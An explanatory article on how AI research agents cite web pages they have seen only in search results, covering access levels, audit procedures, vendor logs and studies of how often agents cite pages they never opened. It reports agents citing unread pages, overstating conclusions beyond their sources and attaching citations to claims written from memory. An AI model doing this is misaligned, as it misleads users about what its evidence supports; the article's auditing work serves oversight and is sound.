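# How AI research agents cite web pages they have seen only in search results

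## What does an AI agent see of a page before it cites it?

A research agent is a language model that searches the web over several steps and writes an answer or a report with citations. Several AI companies sell such agents, often under the name "deep research", and some people now use the reports instead of reading the sources. A citation looks the same whether the agent received the whole page or only its entry in a list of search results. An *unopened citation* is a citation to a page that the agent's tool log never shows it opening. The tool log records the agent's searches, the pages it opened and the text these returned. The cited page may be real and may even back the claim, but what the agent could know about it depends on how much of its text reached the model.

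### From question to citation

Most research agents work in a loop, which Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenResearcher*, set out formally. At step *t* the model produces some reasoning, *r<sub>t</sub>*, and an action, *a<sub>t</sub>*, usually a call to a tool. The tool returns an observation, *o<sub>t</sub>*, and the software adds all three to the history of the run:

*H<sub>t</sub>* = *H<sub>t−1</sub>* ∪ {(*r<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*, *o<sub>t</sub>*)}

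The model uses that history to choose its next step. The loop ends when the model stops calling tools and writes its answer, which can take more than a hundred calls for hard questions. Anything the agent learned about a page during the run must therefore be in one of the observations. If none of them contains the page's text, what the agent writes about the page comes from the search result, the model's training, or a guess.

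The agent turns the user's question into a search query, and the search tool returns a ranked list of results, often ten. Each result has a title, an address and a *snippet*, a short extract of the page. The agent can then search again, answer, or *open* (or *fetch*) a page, which means requesting the page itself in a separate step. The agent that Li and colleagues built also has a "find" tool that locates an exact string in an open page, like Ctrl-F. OpenAI documents the same sequence for its commercial web search tool, which logs the actions as search, open_page and find_in_page.

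Opening the page is optional. According to Li and colleagues, most earlier search agents sent a query, got back one or a few snippets and reasoned directly from those without opening the pages.

On longer tasks, the agent that writes the answer may have seen only another agent's notes on a page. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a main agent hands sub-tasks to subagents, which search, visit pages and send back written reports. The main agent can write its answer from those reports without opening the pages behind them, and its instructions warn that subagents "may misread sources, draw stretched conclusions, or hedge over real gaps". Mistakes can enter at each handover, so *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) scores each agent in a system separately. For three open-source systems, it samples up to ten sentences per agent on each task and calculates a mistake rate for each agent as well as for the finished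 report.

Last, the model drafts its text and adds citations. By default, OpenAI's tool adds inline citations for addresses found in the search results, and records each citation's address, title and position in the text. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) tells its agent to wrap each claim in a tag that carries the ID of a returned snippet, and forbids made-up IDs. Neither requires the agent to open a page before citing it, so the agent can cite a page as soon as it appears in the search results.

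### Access levels

The *access level* of a source is how much of it the agent received. Six levels cover most cases.

| Access level | What the agent has | What this can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | The web address alone | The site, and sometimes a date or topic spelled out in the address | Whether the page still exists, and everything on it |
| Title | The page's name or headline | The topic, at times a headline result | The size, conditions and certainty of any result |
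| Snippet | A short extract that the search tool returns with the title and address | That certain words stand on the page, or in the site's own description of it | The sentences before and after |
| Extract | Passages or a summary that software picked out for some purpose | What the chosen passages report | Whatever the selection passed over |
| Part of the page | A continuous stretch of text, up to a length limit or within a chosen region | What that stretch reports, in context | Everything beyond the cut |
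| Full text | All of the page's text | What the page reports, and what it omits | Whether the page is right |

The levels differ most in whether an agent can tell what is missing from a page. A snippet can be enough to show that a page contains a certain sentence, but the agent needs the full text to confirm that nothing else on the page limits that sentence.

A snippet is also a biased sample of its page. According to Google's *Control your snippets in search results*, Google's software builds snippets automatically, mostly from the page's content, and favours the text that best fits the search. The same page can therefore have different snippets for different searches. Sometimes Google instead uses the page's meta description, a summary that the site's owner writes and Google likens to a pitch. Site owners can also limit a snippet's length, keep chosen passages out of it or block it.

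Search tools for agents vary in how much text they return. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* that the snippets OpenAI's Luna model worked from had a median length of 585 characters, or roughly 90 words. One search tool in *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) keeps only the first 100 characters of the passage it selects, about one sentence.

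Short snippets can still be useful. *CORE* (2026) presents a search system that judges whole passages for relevance and then returns only the best-matching snippet from each. Across three models and three benchmarks, agents answered more accurately with it than with two existing systems. However, those tests used fixed text collections and had reference answers. A well-chosen line can settle a question with a short factual answer, but an agent writing a report that weighs evidence also needs to know under what conditions a finding holds.

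An extract can even reverse the meaning of its source if it leaves out the words that introduce a list as things to avoid. In October 2021 a user found that Google answered a query about what to do after a seizure with a summary of things *not* to do. PhoneArena's *10-year old girl might have died had she followed Alexa's recommendation* describes the case, which the technology site The Verge confirmed at the time.

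Opening a page gives the agent fuller access to it, but not always the full access described in the table's bottom row. QUEST, an open-source research agent, has a "visit" tool that passes the page to a second model. That model returns selected evidence and a short summary, both fitted to a goal that QUEST stated beforehand, so QUEST never receives the raw page. Singha Roy and colleagues count such visits as openings, but caution that the agent still sees only text filtered toward what it was looking for. Other tools return only part of the page's own text. The page-reading tool in *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* cuts the text at about 40,000 characters. This is an example of *truncation*, which means cutting a page or search result at a length limit before the model sees it. The "open" tool in *RIVO* (2026) can display a chosen number of lines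 from a given starting point.

By contrast, the search tool in *DAGent* (2026) returns document content along with the addresses, so its agent may have much of a page's text without opening it. Anthropic's search tool returns page content to its Claude models in encrypted form, so outside researchers cannot tell how much of a page the model received from the search. An agent may therefore have seen text from a page that the log records as unopened. How much it has seen depends on the vendor's tool.

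### An invented example

The drug, the trial and the page in this example are invented. An agent searches for "drug A migraine trial results" and receives this snippet:

> In a 12-month trial of 600 adults with migraine, patients on drug A had on average 2.0 fewer headache days a month than patients on placebo…

Four paragraphs further down, the full page reads:

Nearly all of the benefit occurred in the 200 patients who had migraine with aura. They had 5.4 fewer headache days a month than similar patients on placebo. Among the other 400 patients the difference was 0.3 days, which chance could explain.

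Aura is a set of warning symptoms, such as flashing lights, that some people have before the headache. The two passages agree, because (200 × 5.4 + 400 × 0.3) / 600 = 2.0. The snippet is accurate, but neither group of patients had a benefit of about two days. An agent might cite this page for any of the following five sentences.

| Sentence in the report | Does the snippet justify it? | Does the full page? |
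|---|---|---|
| "One trial of 600 adults with migraine reported an average of 2.0 fewer headache days a month on drug A than on placebo." | Yes | Yes, though the sentence leaves out what a patient most needs to know |
| "Drug A reduces headache days in people with migraine." | No. It turns one trial's average into a general fact | No. The page shows no clear benefit for two thirds of the patients |
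| "Drug A helps patients with and without aura." | No. Aura does not come up | No |
| "The trial found no differences between groups of patients." | No. A gap in an extract is not a finding | No |
| "In this trial, drug A helped mainly patients who have migraine with aura." | No | Yes |

The sentence in the last row is correct, and a fact-checker would pass the citation, but if the agent had seen only the snippet, nothing the search returned would have supported it. If the agent had searched for "drug A migraine with aura", the snippet might well have been the subgroup result, because the extract depends on the query.

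*SearchSwarm* lets its agents cite a page from a search snippet alone only if the snippet directly supports the claim, and they must then mark the reference "(search snippet)". If the snippet is merely suggestive, they must visit the page first. Only the sentence in the top row of the table passes. The rule would exclude the table's false sentences, but it would allow a true one that gives most readers the wrong idea, because it tests only the snippet's words and can't supply a paragraph the agent never received.

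The second row describes the most likely mistake in practice. Singha Roy and colleagues call it *scope expansion*, where a claim repeats a result from a particular setting without stating its limits. They treat it as one form of *smoothing*, which means stating a conclusion more strongly or broadly than the cited sources warrant. They also point to a 2023 study by Tang and colleagues, in which language models summarising medical evidence could overgeneralise by omitting details such as the subtype of a disease, even though they had been given the evidence.

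### Invented, unread or unsupported

A complaint that an agent "made up a source" can refer to any of three faults, and each takes a different check to find.

An *invented address* is one the model made up for a page that never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) test for invented addresses by requesting each address and, if the request fails, looking for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If there is a copy, the page once existed and the link is stale. If there is no copy, they class the address as hallucinated. The test is imperfect because the archive does not hold every page that ever existed. A failed request can also mislead, because many publishers block automated visitors. When Rao and colleagues used a real browser to retry 383 addresses that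 had returned the "forbidden" code, 99.7% belonged to working pages or to operating sites that blocked access.

When an agent cites a real page it hasn't opened, the link works and a reader who clicks it finds nothing wrong. Only the tool log can show that the agent never opened the page. Rules like the one in *DEEPRUBRIC*, which limit citations to what the search returned, guard against invented addresses but don't stop an agent from citing unread pages.

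The remaining fault is a failure of *citation support*, meaning that the cited page, read in full, does not back the claim attached to it. An agent can open a page, receive all of it and still report it wrongly. Detecting this requires comparing the claim with the page, because the error does not show in the log.

An agent can cite a page correctly without opening it, or open the page and still cite it for a claim it doesn't support. If an agent wrote the sentence in the top row without opening the migraine page, its citation is unopened but correct. If another agent read the whole page and wrote that drug A reduces headache days in people with migraine, its citation is opened but wrong.

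Singha Roy and colleagues asked Luna to compare LIMO and s1, two papers on training models to reason from small sets of examples. A second model scored Luna's conclusions from 1 (a reasonable compression of the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). Working from web search, Luna wrote that LIMO "appears stronger in broad benchmark performance", which scored 4. Given the full text of the documents it had cited, Luna wrote that the two papers had run their evaluations differently, so their results did not settle which was better. This conclusion scored 1. With the same documents and an added instruction to keep conclusions within the evidence, Luna called LIMO "the more explanatory and curation-focused paper", which scored 3 because an important qualification was missing. Three attempts at one question can't show how often this happens, but here the full text gave Luna the information it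 needed for the caveat, and Luna still overstated its conclusion in the next attempt with the same text.

An agent may open a page that supports its claim but still have taken the claim from somewhere else. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wallat and colleagues of models that answer from retrieved documents. In up to 57% of the citations in that study, the model had written from memory and then attached a document that seemed to match. A tool log can show that a page's text reached the model before it wrote a sentence, but not that the model used the text.

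## How can an audit tell which cited pages were opened?

To find cited pages that the agent never opened, an auditor needs the finished report and the tool log of the run that produced it. The auditor compares the pages the report cites with the pages the log shows the agent opening. The comparison is easy, but it is harder to decide which addresses lead to the same page and which log entries count as opening a page. Some vendors' logs also lack the entries an auditor would need.

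### Matching citations to the log

The procedure has five steps.

1. Extract the address behind every citation in the report.
2. Merge variants of the same address, so that each cited page appears once.
3. Go through the log and list every page whose text a tool returned because the agent opened it. Merge variants by the same rules.
4. Look up each cited page in the list of opened pages.
5. Divide the number of matches by the number of cited pages.

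The share of cited pages that the agent opened is |*C* ∩ *O*| / |*C*|, where *C* is the set of cited pages and *O* is the set of opened pages. Pages the agent opened but did not cite do not affect this share.

In step 2, Singha Roy and colleagues remove trailing slashes and tracking parameters, which are codes at the end of an address that record where a site's visitors came from. They also merge the abstract page and the PDF of the same preprint. But on some sites, the part of the address after the question mark determines which page loads, so an auditor who deletes all of it counts different pages as one.

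In this invented example, an agent has written a short report on whether free buses attract more passengers. Its log has six entries, shown here with shortened addresses.

| Entry | Action | What the tool returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search: "free buses ridership" | Titles and snippets for a/fares, b/buses, c/study, d/news and e/data |
| 2 | Open a/fares | 9,000 characters of text |
| 3 | Open c/study | An error: page not accessible |
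| 4 | Search: "free buses passenger survey" | Titles and snippets for f/abs/101, g/blog and h/survey, then 4,000 characters under a header that marks h/survey as opened |
| 5 | Open f/abs/101 | 1,500 characters, the abstract of a preprint |
| 6 | Open g/blog | 6,000 characters of text |

The report has ten citations, which point to eight pages once the auditor has merged the variants.

| Citations | Addresses as cited | What the log shows | Opened? |
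|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | a/fares and a/fares/ | Text returned in entry 2 | Yes |
| 2, 7 | b/buses and b/buses?ref=mail | A snippet | No |
| 4 | c/study | A snippet and a failed request | No |
| 5 | f/pdf/101 | Text of the abstract page in entry 5 | Yes |
| 6 | d/news | A snippet | No |
| 8 | h/survey | Text returned inside entry 4 | Yes |
| 9 | e/data | A snippet | No |
| 10 | m/tables | Nothing | No |

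Three of the eight pages count as opened, or 38%. With other rules, the same log gives quite different results.

| Rule | Counted as opened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure above | 3 of 8 pages | 38% |
| Count citations instead of pages | 4 of 10 citations | 40% |
| Do not merge address variants | 2 of 10 addresses | 20% |
| Count only log entries whose action is "open" | 2 of 8 pages | 25% |
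| Count failed requests too | 4 of 8 pages | 50% |
| Count every page that a search returned | 7 of 8 pages | 88% |

The 88% comes from counting every page that appeared in search results as opened, which hides every citation based only on a snippet. A published percentage therefore means little without its counting rule, including how it treats repeated citations. Singha Roy and colleagues count each link once per dataset, so a page that twenty reports cite counts the same as a page that one report cites.

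Two pages in the example need a note beside the count. The agent opened only the abstract of the preprint, but the report cites the PDF, so merging the two addresses wrongly counts the full paper as opened. An auditor checking whether the agent opened full texts should keep the addresses separate. The page m/tables does not appear in the log. Its address may be invented, it may come from the model's training data, or the log may be incomplete, and the matching procedure can't distinguish these possibilities.

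### What counts as an opening

The right rule for step 3 depends on what each vendor's log contains. With OpenAI's tool, Singha Roy and colleagues found that many page openings have no log entry of their own, because the page's text comes back inside the results of other calls, as with h/survey in the example. They therefore looked for the header that marks the text of an opened page, wherever it occurred. Counting only the logged page-opening actions would have missed about three quarters of the openings.

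The same tool also makes it easy to overcount opened pages. OpenAI offers a "sources" field, which its documentation describes both as all the addresses retrieved during a search and as the complete list of addresses "the model consulted". An address can be on that list just because a search returned it, but an auditor could take "consulted" to mean "read". An auditor who used the field as a list of opened pages would get the 88% in the example. The field is more useful for checking whether a cited address came up in the run at all. OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface does not provide complete source lists, so some developers can't make even that check.

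Claude models are difficult to audit because their search results are encrypted. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, in a longer conversation the developer sends the encrypted content back unchanged, and Anthropic's software decrypts it for the model, so the developer has the text but can't read it. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore count a page as opened only if Claude successfully fetched it with a separate tool.

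Claude's log gives a partial view of the encrypted text. Each citation from a search includes up to 150 readable characters of the cited content, and the log reports how many tokens, or pieces of words, the model took in. In Anthropic's example response, a question about the mathematician Claude Shannon's birth date took one search and 6,039 input tokens, which is several thousand words. That total includes the question and any instructions, and it is not broken down by page.

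When a fetch fails, Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* still returns status code 200, the web's code for success, and puts the error inside the response. A script that checks only the status code would count c/study as opened. The auditor should look for the address, the page's text or PDF file and the time of retrieval, which a successful entry contains. Developers can also lose evidence through a setting in newer versions of the search tool, where Claude can run code that filters search results before they reach it. When Claude does this, the setting can remove the underlying search entries from the response, although the default keeps them.

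Singha Roy and colleagues use looser rules for the open-source agents. They count a page as opened if QUEST tried to visit it, and for DR Tulu, another open-source agent, they count calls to its browsing tool. A failed visit could therefore count for QUEST, but a failed fetch does not count for Claude, so their figures for different systems are only roughly comparable.

Singha Roy and colleagues could not measure which pages Google's agent, Gemini Deep Research, opened, because its interface returned the report and its links but no browsing or tool steps. Google's documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, does show a list of "steps" in the response and an option for summaries of the model's thinking. In its example, a program reads a proposed research plan from the last step. A plan or a summary may mention a web page, but neither records what a tool returned. Singha Roy and colleagues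 rightly leave Gemini's row blank, since a zero would suggest that the agent opened nothing.

### Logs with missing pages

A readable log can still be incomplete. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared logs with citations for about 14,000 answers to 7,000 questions. The answers came from eleven versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar. They were logged in March and April 2025 on LMArena, a site where users compare two models' answers to the same question.

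Strauss and colleagues wanted to know how many relevant pages the models used without crediting them. They rebuilt the list of citations from the raw logs, because LMArena's version had errors, and merged addresses that differed only in their parameters. They then excluded citations whose number in the text leads to an empty source, and citations they call "ungrounded", whose address may be valid but isn't in the search log.

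The study tests whether search logs are complete enough for an audit, and there was reason to doubt that GPT-4o's were. It does not measure unopened citations, because it treats every page in the search log as "visited", and an entry in that log does not show whether the model received a snippet or the whole page.

| Model family | Median pages in the log | Median pages cited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 |
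| Gemini | 4 | 0 |
| Sonar | 10 | 5 |

GPT-4o's log seemed to match its citations almost perfectly, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trimmed the log to the pages the model cited. They also found that 7% of GPT-4o's citations were missing from the log. They suggest that either the trimming removed too much or the model cited those pages from memory.

The 7% is weaker evidence for trimming than the paper suggests. If the log had been trimmed to exactly the cited pages, it would still include these, so at least some of the missing pages need another explanation. Dates could help show whether the model remembered a missing page or the log left it out. If the page appeared after the model's training data ended, the model can't have remembered it, and the log is probably incomplete. The finding is also based on logs from spring 2025, and in its current documentation OpenAI promises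 a complete list through the "sources" field.

The effect on an audit depends on which pages the vendor removes from the log. If the log omits pages that the agent opened but did not cite, the share of cited pages opened stays the same, because it is calculated only from cited pages, though the omission would ruin a study of uncredited reading like that of Strauss and colleagues. If the log omits openings of cited pages, the audit will count those pages as unopened.

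An auditor also can't tell from an empty log whether a model searched the web. In 24% of GPT-4o's answers and 34% of Gemini's, the log listed no pages, although search was switched on. The models may have answered from memory, or the vendors may not have disclosed the searches.

Strauss and colleagues call for a standard record of every search, from the query through retrieval and ranking to the final citation, with a fixed ID for each page. They point out that existing monitoring software can produce one. To show which pages an agent opened, the record would also have to include how much of each page's text reached the model.

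### When several agents share the work

If one agent searches and another writes, an auditor has to match several logs. In Nvidia's open-source system AI-Q, "researcher" agents search the web and write notes with citations, and a main agent, the orchestrator, writes the report. According to *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, the orchestrator receives the researchers' notes and a plan, and can retrieve a numbered list of all the sources the system has verified. Each entry has only a title and an address, so the orchestrator can cite a page from its title alone.

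An auditor who checks only the orchestrator's log may find no record of any page being opened. One who pools all the logs will count a page as opened if any agent received it, even if nothing from the page reached the orchestrator. A better audit records, for each cited page, which agent received its text and what that agent passed on.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* describes a method for tracing a claim back through such a system. The method starts with a sentence in the final report that its citations do not support. A language model checks whether the writing agent's full input supports the sentence, whether the supporting passages have citations, and whether the sentence keeps those citations. If any check fails, the error began with this agent. If all pass, the method repeats the checks on the agent that wrote the supporting passage. It stops when it finds an error or reaches the text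 of a web page.

The method takes the page text from the log instead of downloading the pages again, so paywalls and later edits do not interfere. It also uses the log's list of retrieved addresses to discard invented addresses. It treats each entry in AI-Q's title list as a short piece of evidence, so it can detect a citation that is based only on a title.

In one AI-Q run, the search service returned a written answer along with its results. The answer described a new US Space Force office for the region between the Earth and the Moon. It included commitments to share tracking data, but none of the retrieved pages mentioned such commitments. A researcher agent repeated the claim with links to real articles, and the orchestrator accurately summarised the researcher's note. Both agents passed the test against their own inputs, and counting opened pages would not have caught the false claim,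 which reached the reader with working links.

Across twenty AI-Q reports, the method traced 84.7% of the errors to the orchestrator, and most of these were missing or incomplete citations. These results are approximate, because the method doesn't always agree with human judgment. When people labelled 50 sentences by hand, its verdict matched theirs for 76% of them, and the two agreed on the supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences. The method uses those passages to choose the next agent, so a wrong passage can lead it to the wrong agent.

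The approach also requires detailed logs from every agent. The three systems in the study were open source, and each needed its own software to convert its records. For AI-Q, the researchers also had to add code to write the log. In TrajectoryKit, another of the three, the researcher agents do not mark which source supports which sentence. The method therefore credits each sentence with every page that the agent's searches and fetches returned, which biases it toward finding support rather than reporting an error. An outside auditor of a closed commercial system can use only what the vendor releases.

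### Planted codes

An auditor who runs a website doesn't need the vendor's log. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put unguessable codes into test pages on two of their own sites. They gave AI services the address of a page and asked them to quote one of its codes exactly. A model can't guess or remember such a code, so a correct answer shows that the part of the page containing the code reached the model. The sites' access logs record whether the service requested the page.

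Each test page's address included a tag for the service under test. Chen and colleagues matched requests to questions by address and time, so they did not have to rely on the name a visitor gave. This was useful because xAI's software identifies itself as an ordinary web browser. With the code and the access log together, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The answer contains the right code | The answer lacks the code |
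|---|---|---|
| The site logged a request | The service fetched the page, and the text around the code reached the model | The service fetched the page, but the code did not reach the model or the model failed to repeat it |
| The site logged no request | The service used a copy it had stored earlier | There is no sign that the service opened the page |

A service could answer a question about a page without a new request by using a stored copy of the page or by reusing an earlier answer. To rule out reuse, Chen and colleagues asked successive questions about different codes on the same page. If the second code had not appeared in any earlier answer, a correct reply without a new request had to come from a stored copy. A site's access log alone would therefore undercount how often pages are read.

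Some test pages had five codes at known depths. Asking the model for deeper codes shows how far into the page the text it received extends, which a vendor's log entry often does not show. Chen and colleagues tested most conditions at least three times, with new pages each time, so a single failure to repeat a code would not determine the result.

The method cannot be applied to existing reports, because their cited pages contain no codes. The test question also includes a page's address and asks about that page, so the test measures what a service receives when it has a clear reason to open the page, not whether it would have opened the page while writing a report.

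### What an "opened" mark proves

If the auditor counted only successful openings, the mark proves that the agent's software requested the page during the run and got something back. The order of events in the log also shows whether this happened before the agent wrote its answer.

The mark does not prove that the model received the whole page. Anthropic's fetch tool truncates long pages if the developer sets a limit, and one version lets Claude run code that filters the page before the text reaches the model. The tool may also return a stored copy that is older than the current page. In a *silent fetch failure*, a request reports success but returns something other than the page's main content, such as a login form. A log that stores only addresses and status codes would record all of these pages as opened.

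An "unopened" mark shows only that the log has no record of the agent opening the page. The search may still have returned a long passage from the page, or the log may be incomplete.

Auditors should save the text that each tool returned, along with the list of addresses. They can then check whether a fact was in the text the agent received. If the fact is in the cited page but not in the saved text, the agent got it from somewhere else, even if the log marks the page as opened.

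## How often do agents cite pages they never opened?

The most direct evidence comes from Singha Roy and colleagues, who gave 125 research questions to seven systems and checked the links in the finished reports against the systems' logs. Five of the six systems with usable logs did not open most of the pages they cited. The two Claude models opened only 1–2% of the pages they cited.

### Counts for six research agents

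Luna and Sol are OpenAI models from the GPT-5.6 series, and Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 are Claude models. All four searched the web with their own vendor's tools. Each cell gives the number of cited links the agent opened, out of the total it cited on that set of questions. The last column adds up the four sets.

| System | ResearcherBench | ScholarQA-CS2 | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics | All four |
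|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 95 of 496 (19%) | 34 of 256 (13%) | 27 of 291 (9%) | 17 of 190 (9%) | 173 of 1,233 (14%) |
| Sol | 169 of 611 (28%) | 88 of 293 (30%) | 68 of 422 (16%) | 70 of 248 (28%) | 395 of 1,574 (25%) |
| Sonnet 5 | 34 of 1,458 (2.3%) | 19 of 536 (3.5%) | 8 of 750 (1.1%) | 6 of 559 (1.1%) | 67 of 3,303 (2.0%) |
| Opus 5.5 | 12 of 1,277 (0.9%) | 13 of 561 (2.3%) | 10 of 751 (1.3%) | 1 of 471 (0.2%) | 36 of 3,060 (1.2%) |
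| QUEST | 217 of 294 (74%) | 63 of 97 (65%) | 36 of 118 (31%) | 25 of 85 (29%) | 341 of 594 (57%) |
| DR Tulu | 5 of 1,082 (0.5%) | 0 of 445 | 0 of 303 | 0 of 290 | 5 of 2,120 (0.2%) |
| Gemini Deep Research | No record | No record | No record | No record | No record |

The questions called for open-ended answers that draw on many sources, so the figures may not apply to simple look-ups. Singha Roy and colleagues used all 65 questions from ResearcherBench and all 25 expert-written ones from ScholarQA-CS2. From the 167 candidates in the other two sets, they kept the 35 that required a body of literature and had no single correct answer. One question asked for a description of the Sunflower conjecture, a problem in combinatorics, and of progress towards solving it.

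The prompt for the OpenAI and Claude models told them to base every factual claim on the web sources they retrieved and to cite those sources inline. It did not tell them to open the pages.

The share of cited pages that Luna opened fell from 19% on ResearcherBench to 9% on DeepResearch Bench II because it cited more pages without opening more. It cited about 8 pages per question on ResearcherBench and about 16 on DeepResearch Bench II, where its reports were twice as long, but it opened between 1 and 1.5 of them per question on all four sets. QUEST's share fell because it opened fewer pages. It cited between four and seven pages per question on every set, but opened 3.3 of them on ResearcherBench and 1.5 on ResearchRubrics.

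### Report by report

Luna opened an average of 19% of the pages it cited, but it opened none in 45 of its 65 ResearcherBench reports. All 95 cited links it opened were in the other 20 reports, or nearly five per report. If those reports cited about as many pages as the rest, Luna opened more than half of the pages it cited in them. A reader therefore can't infer much from the average about how many cited pages Luna opened for a single report.

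Sonnet 5 opened no cited page in 44 of its 65 reports, almost the same number as Luna, but it cited about 22 pages per report, roughly three times as many as Luna. In the other 21 reports, it opened only 34 pages in total, usually one or two from a long list.

For most of its unopened pages, Luna had only search snippets, with a median length of 585 characters. The source documents for a typical Luna report on ResearcherBench totaled about 78,000 words. If Luna had opened none of them and seen one median-length snippet from each, it would have had about 800 words, or 1% of the total, from which to write a report of about 1,800 words. Luna may have received several snippets from the same page through different searches, and it also saw snippets from pages it did not cite.

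### Why the systems can't be ranked

Because Anthropic encrypts its search results, the table's figures for both Claude models measure only how often they fetched a whole page. The text they received from the search could have been a sentence or most of the page, so Sonnet 5 may have seen more than a snippet of the 98% of its sources that it didn't fetch.

*CITECHOICE* (2026) shows how large that difference can be. Its agent, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, can search up to 15 times per question. Each search returns five results, each with up to 10,000 characters (about 1,500 words) of page text. The agent completed 129 of 130 queries, and its answers cited a median of six documents. The protocol has no separate step for opening a page, so an audit that counted openings would score this agent 0%, even though it may have received the full text of many short pages. Opus 5.5 could likewise have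 seen more of its sources than Luna did, even though it opened only 1% of them and Luna opened 14%.

QUEST's figures, by contrast, overstate how much it read. The study counted 57% of its cited links as opened, but each visit gave QUEST only another model's extract of the page. DR Tulu also had a browsing tool but called it only five times in 125 questions.

The rows for Luna and Sol are the most informative because the researchers could see the text that OpenAI's search tool returned. Together, the two models never opened 2,239 (80%) of the 2,807 links they cited. They wrote one report per question through OpenAI's developer interface, using one prompt. The percentage could be different with another prompt or with the software around a consumer product.

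The missing figures for Google's agent are the largest gap in the table, because that agent cites more than any other system. In an earlier test by Rao and colleagues, a version of Gemini Deep Research averaged 113 links per query, compared with 41 for OpenAI's deep research agent.

### Logs from other agents

Agents in some other tests open many more pages. *LongSearchEval* (2026) ran 16 models on 100 searches each. Depending on the model, agents opened an average of 7.7 to 18.4 different pages per run and included an average of 7.4 to 14.3 links per answer. The similarity of these ranges doesn't show that the agents opened the pages they cited, because an agent could open ten pages and cite ten others from its search results. The link counts also include repeats of the same address.

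Opening a page can give a model little text. In the same data, the model that read the least took in an average of 4,780 characters per run. Every model opened at least 7.7 pages on average, so that model received at most about 620 characters per opened page. This is close to the length of Luna's median snippet, although some of the openings may have failed and returned nothing.

*SearchAuditor* (2026) covers 1,243 runs by several agents, which averaged 25.8 search calls and 10.9 calls to visit pages per run. A single call could include several queries or addresses. Like *LongSearchEval*, the study reports how much the agents opened, but not whether they opened the pages they cited. Both studies suggest that DR Tulu's near-total reliance on search results is not typical of all agents, and that the task and the software may matter as much as the model.

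### Consumer products

Much less is known about which pages agents open in the products most people use. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations that 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek had exported and donated. They extracted the searches, search results and citations from these records, but not page openings.

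| Product | Cited links | Cited links that came from the search results |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 168,510 | 159,580 (95%) |
| Claude | 5,668 | 5,409 (95%) |
| Grok | 1,950 | 1,943 (99.6%) |
| DeepSeek | 7,610 | 7,610 (100%) |

In everyday use, the model first saw nearly every page it cited in search results. When ChatGPT searched the web, it received an average of 28 links per answer and cited four. The records don't show whether it opened those four pages before citing them.

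Amani and colleagues also tested for invented addresses and classed 1–2% of the cited links as likely inventions. Rao and colleagues found a higher rate, 10.7%, across two deep research agents. By comparison, Sol and Luna did not open 75–86% of the links they cited. The studies cover different systems, but the difference is large enough to suggest that agents cite unopened pages much more often than they invent addresses.

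OpenAI's deep research agent may be an exception. It invented fewer web addresses than Gemini's agent, and Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's software might let the agent cite only pages it has visited. They could not verify this without access to the system's internal design.

While ChatGPT's Deep Research mode works, it sends the user's browser a running record of each search, each page it opens and the text that comes back. In June 2026, Konitzny analysed recordings of this data in *How ChatGPT Deep Research reads your site*. The recordings came from more than ten free accounts, with about 20 requests each, ranging from general research to product comparisons.

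Konitzny reports the opposite pattern, in which the agent reads far more pages than it cites. In one session, the agent wrote in its reasoning that a site had nothing specific to cite and that it would rely on general knowledge instead. Konitzny works for Peec AI, which sells software for tracking which pages AI agents read without citing. His claim is plausible, since a thorough researcher also discards many sources, but he gives no counts, so the size of the gap is unknown.

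It also doesn't show how often the agent cites unopened pages. The recordings contain the data needed to work this out, but Konitzny did not publish a comparison of the pages cited with the pages opened.

His measurements of text length are more reliable, because he fetched a sample of the same pages himself and found that the text matched word for word.

| What the agent did | Median text returned |
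|---|---|
| Searched (per result) | About 250 characters |
| Opened a page for the first time | About 5,700 characters |
| Opened the same page again | About 6,200 characters |
| Found a search term within a page | About 435 characters |

Opening a page in Deep Research thus gave the agent over 20 times as much text as a snippet, but usually only about the first 900 words. To see more, the agent had to open the page again further down. It usually did this after finding a search term on the page, and the new text then contained the matching line 95% of the time. In about one in five repeat openings, the agent was just reading on from where it had stopped. The search tool in *CITECHOICE* can return nearly twice as much text as this first opening, from a page the agent never opens.

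Amani and colleagues found signs that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok also use pages they do not cite. Between 14% and 53% of claims matched pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. However, the researchers compared the claims with text they had downloaded from those pages themselves, so a match does not show that the model had seen the supporting passage.

### How students compare

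People can also cite pages they haven't opened. Konca and Mehler (2026), in *What Do Digital Traces Predict?*, studied university students in Germany who researched a question online and wrote an answer. The four tasks included whether Tetra Pak cartons are recyclable and whether heat sticks help with mosquito bites. Software logged the pages the students opened and captured their text. Konca and Mehler mainly tested whether browsing records predict answer quality, but they also checked whether the sources the students named matched the pages the students had visited.

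| What the browsing record shows | Share of named sources |
|---|---|
| A matching visit, with text suitable for analysis | 76% |
| A matching visit, without such text | 8% |
| Other visits, but none that matches | Under 2% |
| No visits at all in that session | 15% |

At least 84% of the named sources therefore matched a recorded visit. Another 15% came from sessions with no recorded visits, where the students may have named sources without opening them or the software may have failed to log their browsing. Without those sessions, the share rises to about 98%. Even 84% is more than three times Sol's 25%.

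The comparison is loose, because Konca and Mehler matched sources by page or by site. A student who opened one article on a news site and named another could count as having opened the source. Singha Roy and colleagues required the agent to have opened the cited page itself. The students also answered different questions from the agents. The analysis of the students did not use the time spent on each page, so the record shows only that a page was open in the browser, and some students may have named pages they barely looked at.

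Part of the difference may arise because a student usually copies an address from the browser after opening the page, whereas an agent can cite one straight from the search results.

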